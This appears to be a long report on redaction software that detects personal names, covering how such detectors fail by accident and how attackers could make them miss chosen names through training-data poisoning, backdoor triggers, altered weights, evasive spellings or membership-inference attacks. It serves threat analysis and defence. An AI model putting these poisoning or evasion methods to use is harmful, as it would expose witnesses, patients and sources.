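# Why and how attackers could make redaction software miss personal names

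## How redaction software finds names and how it can fail

Redaction means removing or blacking out parts of a text before sharing it. Courts redact judgments, hospitals redact patient notes before researchers see them, and companies strip customers' details out of emails and support logs. The hard part is finding the sensitive words, especially people's names, and software now does much of this. California, for example, requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a police report with names and mentions of race removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood built a program called bc2 to redact these reports. They write in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) that prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

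Redaction software misses some names by accident, but someone might also make it miss a name deliberately. The software contains models that learn from examples which words to hide. A person who could alter those examples, or the weights (numbers) inside the finished model, might make it leave a chosen name in place. How realistic that is depends on how the software finds and hides names, and on what else can go wrong in the process.

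Pseudonymisation, de-identification and anonymisation all depend on finding the names in a text. Pseudonymisation replaces identifying details with codes or invented substitutes, but a link back to the person may still exist. De-identification, the usual word in medicine, covers both removing and replacing such details. Anonymisation is stricter and requires that nobody can work out who the person is from what remains. Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2023) note in *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* that ordinary text almost never meets that standard unless an editor rewrites it radically or someone deletes the original.

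### From raw text to masked text

Early tools relied on word lists and patterns. Ferrández, South and colleagues (2012) tested one called MeDS in *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents*. It had a dictionary of about 280,000 personal names and some 40 patterns for dates, phone numbers and similar items. Word lists work poorly for ambiguous words. In an example from Walia and colleagues, "Will" may be a witness's name or a verb. Many newer systems therefore use named-entity recognition (NER), which labels the words in a text that name people, places, organisations and the like. An NER model uses context to label each word. The part of a redaction system that marks personal names in this way is its name detector.

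OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a convenient example because in April 2026 the company published both the model and a detailed model card, which describes how the model works and how it scored in tests (OpenAI, 2026). The licence lets anyone download the filter, adapt it and use it commercially. In August, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) reissued the card under their own names, with the same figures, as *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. The filter has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. It looks for eight categories of information: private persons' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, as well as account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

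One of the card's examples is the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." The software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, each word here counts as one token. The model then gives each token a score for each of 33 tags. One tag is the background label, O, which marks a word that is not sensitive and can stay. Each of the other 32 combines one of eight categories with one of four positions: B for the beginning of an item, I for a token inside it, E for its end, and S for an item that is a single token.

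| Token | Correct tag | What the tag means |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | B-private_person | a personal name begins |
| Morgan | E-private_person | the name ends |
| lives | O | background |
| at | O | background |
| 12 | B-private_address | an address begins |
| 3rd | I-private_address | the address continues |
| St. | E-private_address | the address ends |

The system merges the tagged tokens into two spans and replaces each with a placeholder, so the reader sees "PRIVATE_PERSON lives at PRIVATE_ADDRESS". If the sentence had begun with "Morgan" alone, the correct tag would have been S-private_person. Many medical systems use a simpler scheme with only B, I and O, which works the same way.

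Between the scores and the placeholders comes a step called decoding. The best tag for each token, taken alone, may not add up to a possible sequence, since a name cannot begin and then never end. Privacy Filter uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the best sequence as a whole. It rules out forbidden orders and picks the sequence with the highest total, where

total = start term + token scores + transition terms + end term.

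The transition terms reward or penalise particular moves from one tag to the next.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. "Ben" scores 2.0 for B-person, 1.2 for S-person and 0.5 for O, while "Morgan" scores 1.6 for O, 1.4 for E-person and 0.3 for S-person. Every other tag scores far lower, and the start, transition and end terms are all zero. Picking the best tag for each token would give B followed by O, which the rules forbid. Of the permitted sequences, B–E totals 3.4, S–O totals 2.8 and O–O totals 2.1. The software therefore chooses B–E and redacts the whole name, even though O was the highest-scoring tag for "Morgan" alone.

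If the E score of "Morgan" falls from 1.4 to 0.7, B–E drops to 2.7, S–O becomes the highest-scoring sequence at 2.8, and the reader sees the surname. The operator's settings can also change the outcome. OpenAI provides six adjustable transition terms in Privacy Filter so that users can choose between broader masking and fewer false alarms. If an operator in the original toy case adds 1.5 for staying in the background, O–O rises to 3.6 and the entire name stays visible. An attacker therefore has to change which sequence scores highest. Lowering one token's score may have no effect, or may expose only half of a name.

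Once the filter has marked its spans, the surrounding system can black them out, replace them with placeholders or surrogates (invented names), raise an alert, or send the passage to a person for review. Some designs add a step to select which spans to mask. Papadopoulou and colleagues first detect everything that might be personal, then estimate how much each span would help someone identify the individual, and mask only the spans that carry too much risk. Such a system can leave a name in the text even though the detector found it.

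### Counting what the software misses

If a report contains ten personal names and the software flags twelve items, nine of which are names, it has missed one name (a false negative) and removed three harmless items. Its recall, the share of real names it found, is 9 out of 10, or 0.90. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are names, is 9 out of 12, or 0.75. Researchers often combine the two measures into a single score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.82 in this example.

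Missing a name exposes a person, while masking text unnecessarily makes the document less useful. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) measure privacy with recall and usefulness with precision. They also point out that ordinary recall can overstate how well the software protects people. If a judgment mentions a person four times and the software masks three mentions, recall is 0.75, but the reader still learns the name. Their stricter measure counts a person as protected only when the software has masked every mention.

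They applied both measures to Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Its recall was 0.71 by the ordinary count, but only 0.46 when they counted just the details that identify someone directly, such as full names and case numbers, and required the software to mask every mention. Presidio detected applicants' names but missed all the case numbers, and a case number is enough to look up the applicant.

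The longer a document is, the more likely software is to miss a name in it. If the software catches each mention of a name with a probability of 0.98, and misses are independent, it catches all 50 mentions in a report with a probability of 0.98^50, or about 0.36. Nearly two thirds of such reports would still show a name somewhere. Real misses are probably not independent, since a model that misses an unusual name once is likely to miss it again. The calculation is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows how a tool with excellent recall can still leave names in most of the files it handles.

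### How well Privacy Filter does

OpenAI's main result comes from PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic text in six languages. On a version with corrected labels, the filter reached a recall of 0.981 and a precision of 0.968. The corrections mainly affected precision, since recall was already 0.980 without them. Both figures are calculated from tokens in all categories combined, so 0.981 is not the share of people's names that the filter finds.

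A smaller test in the card does report names separately. OpenAI generated simple English examples in three versions: with a clue to the category just before the item, with the clue just after it, and with no clue. The filter found 99.4% of personal names when the clue came first, 95.5% when it came second and 88.5% when there was none. The drop was much larger for phone numbers, from 91.9% with the clue first to 31.8% without one. One would expect this of a model that depends on context, and tables, lists and form fields may offer little context.

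Unusual formatting also lowers recall. Across all categories, recall was 0.631 on 270 examples with irregular spacing and 0.812 on 219 examples with line breaks in the middle of an item. It was 0.687 on 178 examples where the surrounding words suggested something impersonal. The filter did better on 24 examples of very short or clipped names, with a recall of 0.958. These sets are small, and the card does not break down the results by category except for the clipped names, so they are not enough to give an exact recall for names.

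OpenAI warns in the card that the filter may miss uncommon personal names, names that follow regional conventions, initials, and references with many honorifics. The filter is more likely to miss names that were rare in the training data. OpenAI advises users to test it on their own kind of text and to keep human review in sensitive fields such as medicine and law. In its announcement, the company says the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

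Outside tests have produced worse results. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the filter without further training on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. Personal names were its weakest category, with an average F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.78 for email addresses. A low F1 can come from false alarms as well as misses. On synthetic medical text, false alarms lowered the score more than misses did, with precision of 0.324 and recall of 0.818 across all categories. On general English text from the MultiCoNER benchmark, where Uppala scored only personal names, recall was 0.281.

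Results in other scripts vary even more. Uppala measured an F1 of about 0.03 for names in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi. OpenAI's own multilingual tests gave a recall of 0.890 for Russian and 0.856 for Arabic across all categories. The tests used different kinds of text as well as different languages. OpenAI generated examples in roughly the format of its main benchmark, while Uppala used general, encyclopaedic text. The filter's design may also contribute to the low scores, because OpenAI built it to leave public information alone and encyclopaedias mention many public figures. Uppala's scoring counts a name left in for that reason as a miss.

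Walia and colleagues ran the test closest to daily use, on 1,067 real police narratives from 88 jurisdictions. Privacy Filter left at least one name in 66.6% of them, Presidio in 71.3%, and their own bc2 in 2.1%. They had improved bc2 partly on the same narratives, which favours it. They also used a language model to find leftover names, and a sample of human judgments to correct its errors. Part of the gap may also exist because police reports name officers as well as private people, and Privacy Filter's category covers only private people. Even with a generous allowance for all this, Privacy Filter and Presidio missed names in a large share of real files with no attacker involved.

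### What fine-tuning changes

Organisations fine-tune a pre-trained model before they use it because it can perform poorly on unfamiliar text. A pre-trained model has already learned from general text, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019) showed the benefit with an older kind of model in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*. The model scored an F1 of 0.955 on notes from the source it had learned from, but 0.857 on notes from the University of Florida's health system. After they added extra word features and fine-tuned the model on Florida notes, its score there rose to 0.929.

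OpenAI ran a similar test with SPY, a synthetic collection of medical and legal questions. Privacy Filter had an F1 score of 0.545 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 1% of SPY's training examples raised the score to 0.879, and using 10% raised it to 0.962.

SPY marks only the details of the person asking the question, so under its rules the filter should leave other people's names in the text. Recall rose from 0.795 to 0.960, but precision rose much more, from 0.414 to 0.963. To gain that much precision, the filter had to learn, among other things, to label as background names it had previously masked. OpenAI did this openly, with consistent labels and for a legitimate purpose. The test doesn't show whether a few bad examples among many good ones could make the filter miss one particular name, but it does show that a modest set of labelled text can change which names the filter masks.

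### Which wrong tags leak a name

A name leaks only if its final tag belongs to a category that the system doesn't mask, so many wrong tags are harmless. If the decoder labels "Ben Morgan" as an address, the output reads "PRIVATE_ADDRESS lives at PRIVATE_ADDRESS", which makes no sense but still hides his name. If it labels both words O, his name stays. Other mistakes may or may not leak a name, depending on which categories the operator chooses to mask. For example, a research archive might mask people and addresses but keep organisations, so a person's name that the model mistakes for a company would remain readable.

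Real systems sometimes mislabel a detail but still remove it. Yang and colleagues found that their model sometimes confused account numbers with phone numbers but still removed them from the notes, because both categories were on the list for removal. Pilán and colleagues found that a general NER model with no category for court case numbers tagged them as ordinary numerals, which the system also masked. As a result, its recall for directly identifying details was 0.94, about twice Presidio's. They add that this was luck and would not have worked if the case numbers had contained letters.

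Ferrández and colleagues measured the difference by scoring older tools in two ways on clinical notes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Under a lenient standard that accepted any overlap with the right words, MeDS had a recall of 0.60 when the category had to be correct and 0.78 when any sensitive category counted. The recall of another tool, HMS Scrubber, rose from 0.47 to 0.65. A sizeable share of the errors in a labelling test are therefore not redaction failures, because the tool found the sensitive text but put it in the wrong category.

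Research on attacks calls for the same caution, because a study of NER in general may count an attack as successful if a person's name gets any wrong label. If the model labels the name as a place, a redaction system that masks places will still hide it. For redaction, the relevant attack success rate is the share of targeted names that get a tag the system doesn't mask, usually O.

Pilán and colleagues count a person as protected only if the software masks every token of every mention of that person in a document. A single unmasked surname breaks this condition, so an attacker does not need the software to miss every mention.

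### Four causes of a miss

When redaction software misses the name "Ben Morgan", the redacted file looks the same whatever the cause. The causes differ in who acted, what that person could access, and which other documents have the same fault.

In the simplest case, the model misses a name without any attacker involved. It saw too few names of that kind in training, or the sentence gave it too little context, so the decoder labeled the name O. The figures for Privacy Filter above all measure the model's own errors, including those from the formatting tests, in which OpenAI deliberately altered the text.

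An attacker can also leave the model untouched and alter the text at the time of use, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls evasion. This works only on documents that the attacker can edit. The writer of a document might spell or space a name so strangely that the detector misses it, though a human reader still recognises it. Human readers often do not notice the change, according to NIST, and in text it may be as slight as a look-alike character in place of a letter.

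An attacker can also interfere earlier, by poisoning the training data. For example, someone could add sentences about Ben Morgan to the fine-tuning examples, with his name labeled as background in each. If the attack works, the trained model leaves his name in unaltered documents but still masks everyone else's. NIST calls an attack on a few chosen cases targeted poisoning. The attacker needs some control over the training data but none over the documents the model later processes.

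A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a model might mask Ben Morgan's name as usual but leave it, and perhaps every other name in the file, when the document's header contains an odd phrase. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, so the two causes overlap. But simpler poisoning makes the model miss the chosen name whenever it comes up, while a backdoored model can work perfectly until the trigger appears. According to NIST, backdoor poisoning is more demanding because the attacker must influence both the training data and the text that the model later reads.

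An attacker with access to the model can change its weights without touching the training data. NIST calls this model poisoning, and it can produce either kind of fault. A supplier could do it before the customer downloads the model. Cruder download attacks don't require the skill to alter a model. For example, a fake Privacy Filter repository can harm anyone who installs from it without changing how the real filter tags names.

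## The case that name detectors are worth attacking

The people who worry most about this kind of tampering study hidden faults in AI models generally. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a programme on these faults called TrojAI. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues argue that software increasingly learns its behaviour from data, and that organisations get much of this data, and many finished models, from outsiders they cannot fully check. They expect attackers to have more reason to plant faults as AI spreads through government and business. In one of their examples, an attacker could poison the training data of a model that detects intruders on a computer network, so that it ignores any traffic carrying a hidden trigger.

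A name detector does a similar job, but it checks what goes out. Patient notes and police files stay behind access controls until the software has processed them, and may then go to outside researchers or to anyone who asks. An attacker who cannot break into the archive could therefore make the detector miss a name and wait for the owner to release it. The owner cannot take back copies that have already spread.

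A name detector also gives no sign when it misses a name, whereas a spam filter's user sees the spam that gets through. A reader who finds "Ben Morgan" in an otherwise redacted report may assume he is an official whose name the agency chose to leave in. Morgan himself is unlikely to complain, because he does not use the software and may not know that anyone has run it on a file about him. Reese and colleagues make the general argument about AI models, and its application to redaction is an inference from how redaction works.

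### Where the software is in use

An attacker could reach more text as these tools process more of it. Their largest new use in the United States is in public records. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request documents from the federal government, which may black out exempt material such as private details. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* (September 2026), agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier.

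That same month The Washington Post reported that several agencies were turning to AI for redaction, as summarised in Yildirim's *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (2026). Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, is acquiring a Google tool, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing its own, called FRED. Homeland Security planned to use AI suggestions by the end of September on files covering more than 10% of its requests, or roughly 100,000 to 140,000 documents, according to 24matins' *L’IA va aider l’État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026). Not all the agencies' tools look for names. The Justice Department's redacts video, and the Interior Department uses Microsoft software to find messages between lawyers and their clients.

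HHS was testing AI on its own FOIA requests by late November, as Robles (2026) reported in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. In one run, the system processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. The department says human analysts review and approve every suggestion. It also says no name remained in the pages they reviewed manually, but it does not give the number of those pages.

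Human review could be a hard way to protect against a tampered detector. At five seconds per redaction, checking 148,813 redactions would take more than 200 hours. Those checks would also not reveal missed names, because the software doesn't flag them. To find them, an analyst has to read the text that the software left unredacted. Yildirim adds that people tend to trust automated systems, sometimes over their own judgement, a habit known as automation bias.

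Federal rules do not treat AI redaction as especially risky. In 2024, a subcommittee of the federal FOIA advisory committee asked the Justice Department for guidance on AI in public-records work, but the department had issued none by September 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A 2025 White House memo requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, but its list of uses presumed to be high-impact omits FOIA processing. The FBI classes redaction tools as low-impact, FEDagent reported in *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. An attacker might therefore expect these tools to have weaker defences than face recognition, which the FBI classes as high-impact.

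California prosecutors already use bc2 on police reports, and University College London Hospitals uses a model, AnonCAT, to de-identify notes for research. *Named Entity Inference Attacks on Clinical LLMs* (Sutton, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that AnonCAT was trained on 560 hand-labelled documents and scored an F1 above 0.95 in every category. The model runs in a secure environment with restricted access and monitoring, so a name it misses reaches approved researchers first, not the public.

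Bc2 and AnonCAT each serve a particular kind of text, but a general model can be used much more widely. In July 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) made OpenAI's Privacy Filter available to its customers, who can deploy it "with just a few clicks", according to *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (AWS, 2026). A fault in such a model could affect many organisations at once.

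### Why an attacker would want to choose the misses

Every name detector misses some names, but an attacker can't choose whose names it ordinarily misses. Suppose an archive names 10,000 protected people once each, and the software misses 1% of them at random. A criminal looking for one witness has a 1% chance of finding that person's name unredacted. If the criminal doubles the error rate, the chance rises only to 2%, while recall falls from 0.99 to 0.98, which the operator may notice.

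Now suppose that the criminal makes the model miss that one name with a probability of 90% and changes nothing else. The chance of finding the witness rises from 1% to 90%. On average the software misses fewer than one extra name in 10,000, and recall stays at 0.99 to three decimal places. The attacker's expected gain is

probability that the name stays × value of that name to the attacker.

A targeted attack greatly increases the first term for the one person whose name is valuable, whereas a general rise in errors increases it slightly for everyone.

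Choosing which names the software misses also makes them easier for the attacker to find. In the example, about 100 names remain by accident, scattered among the names of officials and other people whom the operator never meant to hide, but someone who planted a fault knows what to look for. If anyone finds the leak, it will look like another ordinary error.

The advantage shrinks when a file repeats a name many times, since the software may well miss one of the mentions even without an attack. It also matters less to an attacker who wants any names, or who only wants to cause a scandal, because that attacker cares more about the number of misses.

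### What an attacker could gain

The table lists five possible gains. "Demonstrated" means that researchers have achieved the gain in an experiment, and "inferred" means that it follows from how the systems work or from attacks on other kinds of model. None of the five is labelled "documented", which would mean that someone has achieved it against a real organisation's redaction model.

| Gain | Likely attacker | Access needed | Evidence |
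|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing one chosen person | Someone hunting a witness, patient or source | Influence over the model, and a copy of the redacted file | Inferred |
| Harvesting names from a released dataset | A data thief | Influence over the model, and a copy of the dataset | Inferred |
| Passing personal data through a leak-prevention filter | A dishonest employee, or an intruder already inside | Influence over the filter, and a way to send files through it | Inferred |
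| Getting names into a language model's training text | Someone who can later question the language model | Influence over the filter that cleans the text | Recovery of personal data demonstrated, weakening the filter inferred |
| Causing a damaging breach | An extortionist, a rival or an angry employee | Influence over the model, and a way to publicise the leak | Inferred |

The first gain comes from linking a known name to a file. An attacker who teaches a model to skip "Ben Morgan" must already know his name, but may not know whether he appears in the file. Suppose a gang suspects five people of talking to the police. If the model leaves those five names in place and masks all the others, the released report shows which of them, if any, was the informant. A patient or a journalist's source could lose their anonymity in the same way. An attacker with no suspects would instead need a backdoor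 with a trigger that occurs in the right file.

Poor redaction can do this kind of harm without an attacker. Yildirim notes that the Epstein files, the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, came out with redactions that exposed information about his victims. The release is evidence of the harm a miss can do, but it doesn't indicate that anyone has caused one on purpose.

A thief who collects names from a medical dataset may not need the details in the notes, because taking part in a medical trial can reveal a diagnosis (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, *Truth Serum*, 2022). But every extra name the detector misses lowers its recall, so a tester can more easily notice a large theft. It is also unclear whether anyone wants to do this. Sutton and colleagues write that researchers have said little about who would attack clinical models in this field, and less about real attackers.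 They ask whether attackers would want as much data as possible or pursue particular individuals, and whether their motives would be financial, political or something else.

A leak-prevention filter scans outgoing emails and files and stops those that contain personal data. *Unintended Memorization and Timing Attacks in Named Entity Recognition Models* (Ali, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the proposed uses of NER. If an employee could make the filter treat names as ordinary text, a customer list might leave the company undetected. The employee would probably have to hide more than the names, since account and phone numbers could also trigger the filter. There is a precedent in spam filtering, where, according to Reese and colleagues, attackers have gradually weakened Gmail's classifier by changing what it learns to treat as unwanted.

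The attacker wants the fault to become public only when the goal is a breach. The fault must stay hidden until the operator has released enough files, and then somebody has to find it. The attacker might want to collect a ransom, make a rival lose contracts or take revenge, and the fines and lawsuits might put a small operator out of business. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), a paper on face recognition, describes similar motives. It includes personal gain, damage to an organisation's reputation and public leaks among the uses of information stolen through a backdoor.

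### Names in the training text of language models

Developers can use a name detector to remove names from text before they train a language model on it. A name that the detector misses goes into the training text, and the model may later repeat it to a stranger, so an attacker would not need to see the text to learn the name.

Researchers have demonstrated the second half of this. In the experiments in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), language models reproduced 2,934 distinct pieces of personal data from their training text, but most of the apparent personal data they produced was false. In the reference setting, only 27 of 1,632 strings that looked like email addresses matched real ones in the training data. An attacker without the original text would struggle to tell those 27 from the rest. Larger models, however, reproduced hundreds of real addresses per run.

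An attacker who can add text to the training data can make this kind of leak worse. Tramèr and colleagues placed a secret six-digit number in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and trained a language model on it. Blind guessing would take about 500,000 guesses to find the number. An attacker who used the model to rank the possible numbers needed a median of 9,018, and adding 64 poisoned sentences to the training data reduced the median to 230.

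The method makes the model's behaviour depend as much as possible on the one item the attacker wants to know about. Tramèr and colleagues explain it with a much simpler model, which labels an item by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. Suppose three examples vote, and the attacker wants to know whether a certain patient's record is in the training data. The attacker adds two copies of the record, one with the right label and one with a wrong label, and a near-copy with the same wrong label.

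If the real record is in the data, the three closest examples are that record and the two exact copies, and the right label wins by two votes to one. If the real record is absent, the near-copy is the third closest example and the wrong label wins. To find out whether the record is present, the attacker only has to query the model about the patient and check the label.

Large neural networks behave less predictably, but the effect still occurs in them. In a test with an image model, Tramèr and colleagues set the attack so that it wrongly reported only 0.1% of absent images as present. Without poisoning, it recognised 7% of the images that were in the training data. With eight poisoned examples, or 0.02% of the training set, it recognised 59%. They also found that an attacker who controls half of the data, as a partner in a joint project might, could identify everyone else's records about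 eight times more precisely.

Tramèr and colleagues draw on an old principle of computer security, that a system cannot keep data private if outsiders can alter it. This principle is a reason to worry about tampering in general, but their experiments did not involve a redaction filter. Nobody in these studies weakened a name detector and then recovered the missed names from a language model.

### Ways in

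An attacker could start with a public corpus, a collection of text that many developers download for training. Reese and colleagues describe research showing how to do this cheaply. Large datasets are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what developers later download from it. The attacker needs no contact with the victim and can write both the text and any labels that come with it. But the attacker cannot know which organisations will use the data, or what other training they will add.

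A contractor who labels names for a detector has much more direct influence over it, because they decide which words get the background label. The datasets can also be small. In a set the size of AnonCAT's, someone who labelled a tenth of the documents would control the tags in 56 of them. But labellers usually cannot add text, so if Ben Morgan's name is not in the documents, they have no direct way to teach the model to skip it. The risk from contractors is an inference, with no documented case to support it.

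Attackers can reach the most people through downloaded models, and they have already used a fake redaction tool as bait. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that the security company found on May 7, 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The fake had an almost identical description and reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number. The download included instructions to run a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers.

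The incident shows that attackers can get a counterfeit redaction model in front of many people. These attackers wanted passwords, however, and HiddenLayer reports no change to how a model marks names. An altered model would be harder to spot than malware, because there would be no suspicious program to find. Reese and colleagues cite one demonstration of such tampering with another kind of model. In PoisonGPT, researchers offered an altered language model under a name that resembled a trusted one.

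Attackers could also reach models through the services that host them. The security company Wiz found weaknesses in the AI platforms of Hugging Face and the business software company SAP. On Hugging Face, Wiz's researchers could get into other customers' private models. Reese and colleagues say that such weaknesses would let an attacker begin to modify the models. Wiz reported the SAP flaws so that SAP could fix them.

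Insiders need none of these tricks. They may be able to edit the training data, the weights and even the tests, and they know whose files the system will process. Most of the insider cases Reese and colleagues describe involve stealing code or trade secrets. The exception is an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged the training of an AI model. Little is public about what the intern did, but the allegation suggests that even a junior employee may have enough access to sabotage a model.

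These routes suit different attackers. Somebody who wants to expose a particular witness needs to reach the one system that will process the witness's file, which is easier for an insider or a contractor. A thief or extortionist who will accept any victim can release a tampered model and wait. Reese and colleagues concede that nobody has yet seen hidden triggers used in real attacks. When they ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They say this doesn't guarantee safety, and they base their case on incentives they expect to grow.

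### Attacks that read names out of the detector

Some attacks on name detectors instead try to recover real names from the trained model, which learned from documents containing them. These attacks don't change the model's behaviour, so the redacted files can still be perfect.

Ali and colleagues tested a version of this on spaCy, an open-source language toolkit whose NER models many people adapt. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a spaCy model on private data and lets customers send it text. The attacker also sends it text, to try to work out whether a certain word was in the private data. This kind of attack is called membership inference.

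Their first attack uses the model's confidence scores, which can differ for words it has memorised, possibly after seeing them only once in training. On a redaction task with medical data, the attack ranked a random word from the training data above a random word from outside it 70% of the time (an AUC of 70%). Random guessing would score 50%. The attacker had to know or guess the sentence around the word.

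The second attack measures how long spaCy takes to process a word. SpaCy keeps a list of the words it has seen, and its processing time is different for words already on the list. This difference gave the attack an AUC of 99.23%. The attack applies only to models that keep such a list.

Sutton and colleagues tried a harder attack on AnonCAT. They ran notes through it with the patient's name already removed, then trained a second model to guess the name from AnonCAT's internal values. With one guess per note, the second model got about 2% of the names right. They estimated that the attack could recover at most 2–8% of names, depending on the number of guesses and the attacker's access. An attacker would also have no easy way to tell the right names from the wrong ones.

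Even that may overstate how much AnonCAT reveals about its training data. The names in the test came from American records, while AnonCAT was trained on British ones. Sutton and colleagues also split the American records by file. Each patient had several files, so the guessing model may have already seen some of the test names.

They also tested a defence called differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model retains less about any one record. At the strictest setting, the attack recovered fewer names from the training data, but AnonCAT's recall, the share of the details it was supposed to remove that it actually found, fell from 0.989 to 0.699.

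## The case that unplanned misses and simpler crimes matter more

The case for treating tampered name detectors as a lower priority is that redaction software already misses many names without any tampering, that readers can identify people from the details left in a text, and that stealing the original files is easier than tampering with a detector. This case holds even if tampering is possible. An organisation with a limited budget might therefore do better to spend it on improving accuracy, deciding what to release, and protecting its passwords.

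### Names that software misses on its own

The UK's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected side effects from medicines and vaccines. Patients and doctors write the reports in their own words and sometimes include names. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a language model pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, to find these names. They fine-tuned it on 467 Yellow Card reports and 521 records from i2b2-2014, a public collection of medical notes with labelled names. They tested it on 5,042 other Yellow Card reports, chosen at random.

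Only 71 of the test reports contained names, and the model missed at least part of a name in 13 of them, or 18%. Its recall was 94% for words of more than three characters and 75% for shorter ones such as initials. One of the researchers reviewed the 13 leaks and judged that one would identify a person directly, two would do so when combined with other details in the report, and the other ten would probably not identify anyone.

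These numbers are small, but the scheme had received 124,420 reports through its websites and apps by late November 2020. At the same rates, the model would leave part of a name in about 320 of them and text that directly identifies someone in about 25. The second figure is based on a single case, so it could be far too high or too low.

That single case was a full name of Indian origin, and Meldau and colleagues tried to find out why the model had missed it. The model found the same name when they put it into a different report. It also found the other names they put into the original report, including other Indian ones, except for the "John" in "John Smith". Nobody could have predicted the error from the name or the report alone.

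Other misses follow a pattern. For *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (2020), Hartman, Howell and colleagues trained a model on one part of i2b2-2014 and tested it on the rest, which had 15,201 sensitive items. The model missed 116 items, 14 of them labelled as names. Three were doctors' initials, one was a single-letter suffix and one was a labelling mistake in the data. The other nine were names that are also dictionary words, such as "Guy" and "Strong". *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) gives May, Jordan and Brown as further examples of names that a detector can recognise only from context.

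The training and test notes in that experiment came from the same collection, which made the task easier. When Hartman and colleagues ran the model unchanged on five other sets of medical notes, it found between 87.5% and 95.5% of names. Removing identifying details by hand is not a safe alternative, since they cite an average recall of 81% for people who do it.

Detectors can do much worse outside medicine. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) reports that Presidio found 68% of the names in descriptions of road accidents. The best system in the comparison, which combined a fine-tuned language model with other tools, found 76%.

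People can find accidental misses in a very large dataset simply by searching for them. In July 2026 the European Commission told Google's parent company, Alphabet, how to anonymise search records before sharing them with competing search engines. Under these rules, software looks for names and other identifiers in each query, and Alphabet removes the query if too few people have searched for them. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined six months of real records that Alphabet had prepared this way.

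They searched for a phrase people commonly use when they mention their own name. They found hundreds of queries in the Irish records, and several thousand in the Spanish records, with full names that the detector had missed. They identified dozens of private individuals by combining the names with details such as birth years and locations. The Irish set alone held billions of records, so the leaks were a tiny share of the total. Sánchez and colleagues explain that people type search queries without capitals or grammar, so a name can look like a string of ordinary words.

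### Small changes to the text

Untidy writing can make a detector miss names even when the writer doesn't intend it. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested three tools on 100 tidy examples and 560 untidy ones, with problems such as typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or a mix of languages. SpaCy and Presidio, which uses spaCy to find names, both found 96.7% of personal names in the tidy text and 95.1% in the untidy text. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, found only 73.3% in the tidy text and 77.7% in the untidy text. Untidiness affected place names far more, and all three tools missed over half of them in the untidy text.

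The results for personal names are probably too favourable. Zafar and Nowaczyk filled templates with invented names and counted a name as found if a tool marked any part of it. A tool that marks only part of a name may leave the surname visible after redaction. de Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter can misjudge where an item starts or ends in long or heavily punctuated documents. Presidio missed names in most files when Walia and colleagues tested it on real police reports.

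*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a similar test on 300 medical notes, in which the researchers changed one feature at a time. Replacing the names with other names did not significantly reduce either model's recall. Changing the formatting or the dates themselves had larger effects, especially on the model trained on hospital notes.

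Someone who wants a detector to fail can look for more damaging changes. *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023) tested this on general NER models, not redaction software. Changing a single word in a sentence disturbed the models' tags in roughly 55% to 73% of English sentences and 85% to 93% of Chinese ones. These figures overstate the danger to redaction because they count every sentence with a disturbed tag, even if only the new word's tag was affected, rather than only sentences where a name would stay visible.

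An employee who wants to get a customer list past a leak-prevention filter does not need to poison the model, because they control the file and can alter its text instead. Someone hunting for a witness usually cannot use this kind of attack, because they cannot edit the police report.

### Why accidental misses may not satisfy an attacker

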